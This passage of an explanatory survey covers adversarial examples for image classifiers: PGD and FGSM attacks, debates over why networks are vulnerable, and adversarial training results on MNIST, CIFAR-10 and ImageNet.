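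A fixed step size also limits which images the attack can reach. With steps of 2, a budget of 8 and a start at the original image, each pixel can take only nine values, ignoring any effect of the valid range. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that unsuccessful runs often fall into cycles. In a simple case, one pixel stays at the edge of its interval while another jumps back and forth across its best value, because every step is equally long. Once a run returns to an earlier image, the gradient is the same as before, so all later steps repeat too. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop as soon as an image repeats, which reduces the number of steps by up to 96%, depending on the network, without changing the measured robustness.

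In their tests, attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, needed a median of three steps with a budget of 4/255. PGD can often bring the accuracy of undefended models close to zero, so the modest results of the untargeted iterative attack on Inception v3 are not typical of untargeted attacks. Even on networks trained to resist attacks, most successful attacks need relatively few steps, but some images take thousands. Since nobody can tell in advance which images these are, researchers have long recommended at least 1,000 steps for a serious test.

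Another option is to vary the step size. Auto-PGD, a later version of the attack, shortens its steps when progress stalls and resumes from the best image found so far. *SORA* (2026) describes standard PGD's fixed step size as a limitation that can greatly slow convergence. But Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often did as well as Auto-PGD or better, so the simple version remains a reasonable first attack.

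### When do the extra steps help?

Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels. Its accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under 7 steps of PGD and 3.5% under 20 steps, so most of the gain came in the first 7 steps. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss towards the edge of the box. With small budgets, the two attacks often find similar adversarial examples because the loss is nearly linear throughout the box.

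An attacker can check whether PGD's extra steps are needed by comparing successive gradients. *SORA* uses the cosine similarity of the first two gradients in a PGD run, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the similarity is high, a single step is a good substitute for several. In networks where training against one-step attacks has gone wrong, the similarity falls to about zero, and one-step attacks fail while PGD succeeds.

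It is less clear whether the extra steps help a black-box attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples transferred somewhat less well than one-step examples between ImageNet networks, and considered one-step attacks best for black-box use. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD examples transferred better than FGSM examples. When they made examples on one ordinary network and tested them on another of the same design, the second network's accuracy was 32.9% on FGSM examples and 6.6% on PGD examples. They think transfer is probably easiest between networks of the same design, so an attacker who knows less about the target should expect less success.

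### 100,000 random starts

PGD can be expected to find at best a local maximum, a point from which no small permitted change raises the loss. If some maxima are much higher than others, a run may end on a low one and make the classifier look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues investigated this on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist PGD, using five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. For each example, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and continued every run until the loss levelled off.

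The runs ended in many different places. Two end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees, as they would be for unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so these were separate peaks. Some of the changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM's never do.

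The peaks, however, were very similar in height. For each example and network, the 100,000 final losses clustered narrowly, with no extreme outliers. Losses were much lower for the networks trained to resist attacks than for the ordinary ones, but just as concentrated.

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also concludes that there are many local maxima. It uses an attack without gradients, which changes randomly chosen pixel values and keeps the changes that don't lower the loss. Different random seeds led to different successful changes. This is weaker evidence, because a random search can stop in different places even when there is only one maximum.

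### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input, but no higher derivatives. Based on the restart study, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack will find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack, and researchers can train and test against one attack instead of dozens. Mądry and colleagues compare this guarantee to those in cryptography, which usually cover only attackers with limited computing power. They argue that first-order attackers are a sensible class to choose because nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods.

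The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, and argue only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. The restart study gives this limited support. If the starting points that lead to a higher maximum make up 0.003% of the box, 100,000 random starts have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The chance drops to less than 10% if those points make up only a millionth of the box. An attacker needs only one such point, and may have better ways to find it than random starts.

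Similar losses don't guarantee similar rates of attack success, either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares how two networks trained to resist attack respond to 20 steps of PGD. In both, the loss rose much more slowly than in an ordinary network before levelling off, and the average final losses differed by only 0.052. The paper still reports that one network resisted attack better than the other, and concludes that average loss is not a reliable measure of robustness.

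PGD has some theoretical support. Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it comes close to a local maximum of the loss in a reasonable number of steps. But their proof assumes an untrained, wide two-layer network with random weights, a squared-error loss and a small L2 budget. They don't compare the local maximum that PGD finds with the highest one.

The best way to find out what PGD misses is to compute the right answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for small networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any one combination of settings the network is linear. A solver can work through the possible combinations, ruling out most of them early, until it either finds an adversarial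 example or proves that none exists. For one type of MNIST network, with a separately trained version for each budget, it settled the question for every test image:

| Budget ε | Error rate under PGD | Exact worst-case error rate | Missed by PGD (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |

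PGD found nearly all the errors at the smallest budget but missed about a fifth of them at the largest. It was much more likely to fail when the smallest change that caused an error was close to the full budget. These misses don't refute the conjecture, because the solver doesn't follow gradients, but they show that adversarial examples exist where PGD finds none. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure.

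Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) challenge the conjecture in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. Their attack computes bounds on the network's output over a region around the current image, uses the slope of those bounds to find a promising starting point, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. They repeated the restart study on two MNIST images. PGD found no adversarial example for either image in 100,000 random starts, and the losses were tightly concentrated, as Mądry and colleagues had reported. The new attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of its 100,000 starts.

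Wang and colleagues chose the two images because PGD failed on them and their own attack succeeded, so these figures don't show how common such cases are. In their wider tests, with equal running time, their attack succeeded on 56.2% of images against one network, compared with 39.2% for PGD, and on 44.4% against another, compared with 34.4%. On the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 11.6% and 7.2%. Running PGD for longer might close some of that last gap, because Mądry and colleagues had reached an error rate of 10.7% on the same network with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

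Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD is not the ultimate first-order attack. This depends on how "first-order" is defined, because the conjecture covers only attacks that use the gradient of the loss at a point, while theirs also uses the slope of a bound over a region. The distinction matters little to a developer whose classifier fails. The result also shows that PGD's weakness was its random starting points, since the same steps succeeded from better ones.

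Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, using an attack on ReLU networks that doesn't use gradient descent. Robust accuracy under this attack was similar to that under PGD or significantly lower. PGD is therefore a strong default, but it doesn't replace testing with other attacks, especially on a network whose gradients are misleading.

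## Why are accurate classifiers so sensitive to small changes?

An ordinary network can be very accurate on test images and still fail on almost every slightly altered one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained one that labelled 95.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 4.49% with an L2 budget of 0.25 and to zero with a budget of 0.5. The larger budget allows a typical change of about two brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value.

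These figures are compatible because test accuracy is an average over images that actually occur, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image near each of them, which may practically never occur by chance. This doesn't explain why such small changes make the classifier fail. Researchers have proposed many causes, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that they still have no consensus.

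Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of possible images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones, but gets every rational number wrong and every other number right. A randomly chosen number is practically never rational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there is an error arbitrarily close to every test case. The analogy shows that a classifier can be highly accurate and still have errors close to every input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier.

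### The linearity hypothesis

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed almost the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build networks from ReLUs and maxout units, which are piecewise linear, because such networks are easier to train. If the logits behave roughly like weighted sums of the pixels, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the logits, as in the arithmetic behind FGSM.

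The hypothesis predicts that errors fill broad regions rather than small pockets, because once a linear score crosses the boundary between two labels, it keeps moving away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an MNIST "4" forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recording the ten logits. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is good evidence against pockets, although the published plot covers only one image.

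Linear models also give more extreme scores further from the training data, so we would expect them to be confident about nonsense inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of them. A radial basis function (RBF) network never did, because its units respond strongly only to images close to a stored template, so its confidence fades with distance. FGSM still made the RBF network wrong on 55.4% of test images, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build more capable networks along these lines, but the ones that resisted attack fitted even their training images poorly.

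Goodfellow et al. tested the linear explanation most directly by studying how adversarial examples transfer between models. They hypothesized that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and showed them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and to an RBF network, which is not. On images that both the maxout network and the model compared with it got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

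The gap of 30 percentage points fits the hypothesis, but the RBF network's score is also well above the 11% agreement expected from two models picking at random among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model, since it agreed with the softmax classifier about equally often. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any two classifiers tend to mistake a 4 for a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

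### Is a linear classifier always vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity is enough to cause them. They object that the FGSM arithmetic includes only the change in the score. If an image has 50 times as many pixels, with similar weights and brightness values, an attack can move the score 50 times as far, but the score is also about 50 times as large, so the extra pixels don't help the attacker.

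To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 change needed to fool them on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the image's width, so the typical change per pixel stayed about the same. Adding pixels is therefore not enough to make a linear classifier more vulnerable. However, enlarging an image adds almost no new detail, so the result may not apply to photographs taken at a higher resolution.

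They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is either all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each kind learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. To change its label, an attacker has to turn the right half past medium grey, and by then a person would also be unsure of the label. So not every linear model is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, but their argument gives no way to tell which problems will be affected.

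The MNIST attack on a linear classifier also looks different from the attack on GoogLeNet. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen no trace of a 3 or a 7, but Tanay and Griffin found that the logistic regression's weights closely resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. They argue that the attack on the linear model makes a visible and fairly meaningful change, and so can't explain why a deep network responds to a faint pattern that looks like noise.

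### Tilted boundaries

One explanation is that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A classifier has to draw its boundary correctly only where the images are. The training data hardly constrain the boundary elsewhere, so it may pass very close to the images without cutting through them.

Suppose each image is described by two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while b is close to zero for every image, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If a classifier uses a as its score, an attacker has to change a by 1 to reach the boundary. A second classifier uses the score a + 100b. On real images, the extra term has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it almost never changes the predicted label, and the two classifiers are equally accurate. But the second classifier's boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly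 vary, so an attacker can reach it by changing b by about 0.01, which is 100 times smaller than the change the first classifier requires.

Tanay and Griffin derive a formula for how much tilting the boundary affects the labels of ordinary data. It assumes that the data follow a normal distribution in the plane of the tilt, centred on the boundary, with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

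This shows that accuracy and vulnerability can vary almost independently, but not that deep networks tilt their boundaries in this way. Tanay and Griffin experimented on linear classifiers, where weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights) led to overfitting, tilted boundaries and strong adversarial examples. If overfitting were the whole explanation, the patterns that attacks add would be useless for labelling new images. Nor do attacks work only by leaving the thin region where real images lie, since *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites work that found adversarial examples within it.

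### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each ReLU is either on or off, and its gradient changes abruptly at the edge of each piece. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced ExactLine, which finds every such edge along a line between two images, and used it to examine the line from an original image to its FGSM version.

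The FGSM line crossed many pieces, so the network was not linear over the whole step. It also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks, although in a quarter of cases it crossed no more. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, because crossing many pieces would not matter if the slope were almost the same in each. The average difference was more than 250%.

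They conclude that they have falsified the basic assumption of the linearity hypothesis. They are right if that assumption is that the network is linear, or nearly so, over the whole step. But FGSM only needs the loss to rise enough overall between the start and end of the step. An average difference in gradients doesn't show whether the gradients changed direction or mostly grew larger, and larger gradients in the same direction would help the attacker.

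A further finding is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that excessive linearity causes the vulnerability. For the same change in the input, networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks, when one would expect them to have more. Ilyas and colleagues make the related point that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the linearity hypothesis, in which the gradient at the original image is often a good enough guide for a successful attack and many small changes can add up. But the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured were not linear over the whole step, and linearity alone is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why training gives a network large slopes in directions that people hardly notice.

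### Are errors unavoidable in high dimensions?

Some researchers argue that images have so many dimensions that any classifier must be vulnerable. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem about the normal distribution, shows how this could happen. Suppose an image consists of n independent values, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of such images. Then at least half of all images lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.66, whatever shape the region of errors has.

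These distances don't depend on n, the number of values in an image, but two random images are typically √(2n) apart, or about 78 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. In high dimensions, nearly every image is therefore much closer to an error than to another image, even though the classifier is 99% accurate.

The weak point of these theorems is their assumption about the data. Photographs don't look like independent noise, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) argues that each class of real images occupies too small a region for them to apply. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that such limits can't fully explain what happens in practice, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections.

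Input dimension still seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* compares the same image collections at different resolutions. On one collection, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, so the typical change per pixel fell to about a quarter. This contrasts with Tanay and Griffin's result on enlarged digits, but they tested linear classifiers rather than deep networks. The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, in real images or in the networks.

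### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make within the budget. A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. A faint texture that occurs slightly more often in photographs of cats could be one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

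To test whether networks really use such features, they built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the correct labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a new label. In one version they drew it at random from all ten classes. In the other they moved every label to the next class in the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
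3. They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until the ordinary network gave the image its new label.
4. They saved the altered image under the new label. A person sees a cat labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet restricted to nine broad groups of animals, using a budget of 3.

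| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with shifted labels gave the more striking result. The network trained on it never saw a correctly labelled image, yet it classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would have scored 10%. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have called a cat a "deer" and got almost every test image wrong. It must have linked the label "deer" to something in the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer.

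The result also depends on the network used to make the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations from a network trained to resist attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. They had expected this because such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so small changes made against it don't contain those features.

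In a second experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. To make a new version of each training image, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They then trained a network on the new images in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 85.4% without attack and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, accuracy was 4.49% for a network trained on the original images, and 0.82% when the new images were made using an ordinary network instead of a robust one. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, and ordinary training doesn't always produce it.

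### The published replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies with new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He built a simple linear model that could use only robust features. Trained on the images with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage could explain a good part of that result. (The figure to compare this with is 63.3%. Goh gives 88%, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet.) With shifted labels his model reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the stronger experiment.

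Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace argues that the labels leak information about the first network, so the new one partly copies it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that the new network copies features, but consider this their own explanation. Copying helps only if the first network had learned useful features. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and that association helps on real test images.

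*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step moved the attacked network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong label 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD.

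Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on standard PGD images scored 23.7% on the correct labels of the test images. A network trained on his own images scored 2.5% and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned the shifted labels from the objects in the images, such as "deer" for cats, and not from the perturbations.

He also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data can be classified robustly. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust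 if he stopped training early. This result is much closer to Tanay and Griffin's account, which attributes the vulnerability to overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that removing overfitting and similar faults will not remove all adversarial examples, not that all such examples come from useful features or that the dataset alone is responsible. The shifted-label experiment supports this claim well for the examples that standard PGD finds. It doesn't show what share of all adversarial examples come from useful features, and Nakkiran's attack suggests that examples that don't are easy to find too.

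### Why the same examples fool different networks

If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that exploits those features should fool both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images they had made with a ResNet-50. They also trained each design in the ordinary way and tested it on the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The designs that had learned most from the perturbations in the shifted-label images were fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer to other networks and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

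Goodfellow and colleagues explained the agreement they observed between models by saying that different models learn similar weights, and shared features in the data would be one reason for that similarity. Features that only nonlinear models can use would account for mistakes that a linear classifier doesn't share. Errors from overfitting should depend on the particular training images and so transfer less well. The MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that errors come from both shared features and overfitting, because transfer was weaker between networks trained on different halves of the data but didn't disappear.

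In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati suggest that adding training data reduces a network's average error faster than its largest errors, so rare but serious mistakes remain. They concede that this doesn't explain why the mistakes transfer between different network designs.

### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

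Two recent papers look for a cause inside the network. Networks appear to represent more concepts than their layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer consists of two numbers but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. Moving the layer's output by one unit towards one concept then lowers the readings for the other two by half a unit each. An attacker can use this interference to weaken the evidence for "stop sign" by adding faint evidence for unrelated concepts. In a layer with hundreds of concepts, many such small contributions can add up.

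In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built artificial tasks that let them control the amount of superposition, and found that superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable. Successful attacks on real image classifiers also had the structure that their theory predicts. They suggest that their theory complements explanations based on the data, and that it may explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks with similar training may arrange their concepts in similar ways.

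Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of this sensitivity. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they tested only the effect of robust training on superposition, so it remains unclear whether reducing superposition would make such a network more robust.

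*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes another cause, which is that the set of all images a network classifies as examples of a concept extends in far too many dimensions. If so, some part of the set for "speed limit" is likely to lie close to any given photograph of a stop sign. This explanation is compatible with superposition and with non-robust features, and nobody has yet shown that one of these causes underlies the others.

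### Does a fooled classifier understand anything?

Because of their attacks, Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that classifiers truly understand their tasks. They compared the models to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing on ordinary data but is a façade elsewhere. FGSM and PGD show that changes people ignore can alter a network's label, even when the network's confidence is high. But these attacks rely on carefully chosen directions, and random noise of equal size usually leaves the label unchanged.

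A network can be fooled by these attacks and still have learned something real. In the shifted-label experiment, patterns taken from an ordinary network were enough to label new photographs far better than chance. In Nakkiran's version, where the perturbations were of no use, a network of the same general type learned from the visible objects. Networks therefore learn something partly different from what people use, and Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes should not matter.

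People are somewhat sensitive to these changes too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Perturbations designed to transfer between many networks pushed people's answers towards the wrong class. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down, and these had less effect. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like, for example, a cat, when neither showed one. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance. This suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same patterns. But a slight preference between two pictures is a much weaker effect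 than a confident wrong label, and people in the second study could not answer "neither".

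## Can a classifier be trained to resist these attacks?

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means making adversarial examples during training and teaching the network their correct labels. It works only partly. The best network on the main public leaderboard labels about 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack with a budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network gets none right. How well the defence works depends heavily on which attack is used to make the training examples.

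### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the set S of permitted changes:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attack is the inner maximisation, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately, and the training is the outer minimisation. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

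The formulation gives training a precise goal, which is to bring the inner maximum for each image below ln 2, or about 0.69. The inner maximum is the highest cross-entropy loss over all permitted versions of the image. If it is below ln 2, the true label has a probability above one half for every version, so the network labels them all correctly. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss under PGD doesn't prove that the network is safe.

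### One training step

A single update of the weights goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its box and run PGD from there against the current weights.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the loss for their true labels, and backpropagate it to the weights.
4. Update the weights as in ordinary training and discard the altered images.

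Each update changes the weights, so the next batch needs new adversarial examples. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues don't use restarts in training because each image is used many times, with a new starting point each time.

The four-pixel classifier from the derivation of FGSM had weights (2, −1, 3, −2). FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowered its score from 1.0 to −0.6, which changed the label. To show what an update does, the table compares one step of gradient descent on the original image with one step on the altered image, using a step size of 1 and keeping the constant b at zero.

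| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Score on the original image | Worst score in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2, −1, 3, −2) | 8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| After an ordinary step | (2.13, −0.87, 3.13, −1.87) | 8 | 1.27 | −0.33 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.19, −0.55, 3.19, −1.55) | 7.48 | 1.65 | 0.15 |

After the adversarial step, the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Most of this gain comes from the step being longer, because the loss and therefore the gradient are larger at the altered image. But only the adversarial step reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an attacker can move the score.

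For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues write the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the score of the correct class. This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. But the subtraction happens inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the classifier is confident enough. In deep networks, L1 regularisation was a poor substitute for adversarial training. On MNIST, an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left a maxout network with an error rate of over 5% on its training images, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results.

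### What Danskin's theorem contributes

The update treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker's best change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is valid. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies continuously, and exactly one permitted change δ* gives the highest loss, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. The trainer can therefore find the worst image first and then take an ordinary training step on it.

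Deep networks don't meet these conditions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues expect this not to matter because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds local maxima instead of the global one, but Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against the attack that PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and relies on the method working well in practice against the kind of change used in training.

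A more serious problem arises when several changes to an image produce the same highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step based on any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. To see how the corollary can fail, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both currently zero, and the attacker has two options, which give losses of 1 + a and 1 − a + b. Both losses are 1. A trainer who looks only at the first option lowers a by 0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss has increased. A smaller step would still increase it, but by less. Lowering a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

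Danskin's theorem is sound, but the proof of the corollary is flawed. The proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, then assumes that the loss must fall when they move the opposite way. At a kink in the loss, where two attacks are equally bad, it can rise in both directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the practical risk that updating a model against one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

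It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues found that a method using several adversarial examples made robustness on CIFAR-10 rise faster early in training. But plain PGD training still gave better results for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the values inside a network, and they say that current theory can't explain why. Alternating between attack and training can also fail. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that if attacker and trainer take turns giving their best response to each other, they may never converge, even when the classifier is linear and the game has a stable, robust solution. The case for adversarial training is therefore mainly experimental.

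### Training against FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues made the first practical attempt in 2014, using FGSM. They trained the network to minimise the average of its loss on each clean image and its loss on the FGSM version of that image, and generated new adversarial examples throughout training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, its average confidence on the altered images it still misclassified was 81.4%.

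Training on random noise didn't work nearly as well. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel during training, the error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%, and with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε it was 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a hard image to learn from.

Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on clean images. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the error rate on the ordinary test set fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training. The paper sought better accuracy as much as security, and it tested the network's resistance only with FGSM examples. The 17.9% error rate on those examples is therefore weak evidence of how the network would have done against an attacker who takes several steps.

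Mądry and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8 brightness levels and three copies of a wide residual network that differed only in their training:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones because of label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues had described in 2016. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change and makes only one change per image, always at full strength. A network can learn to shape its gradients so that the change to a frog looks different from the change to a ship, and then infer the label from the change. This network learned to recognise FGSM's changes but became no less sensitive to other changes in the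 box.

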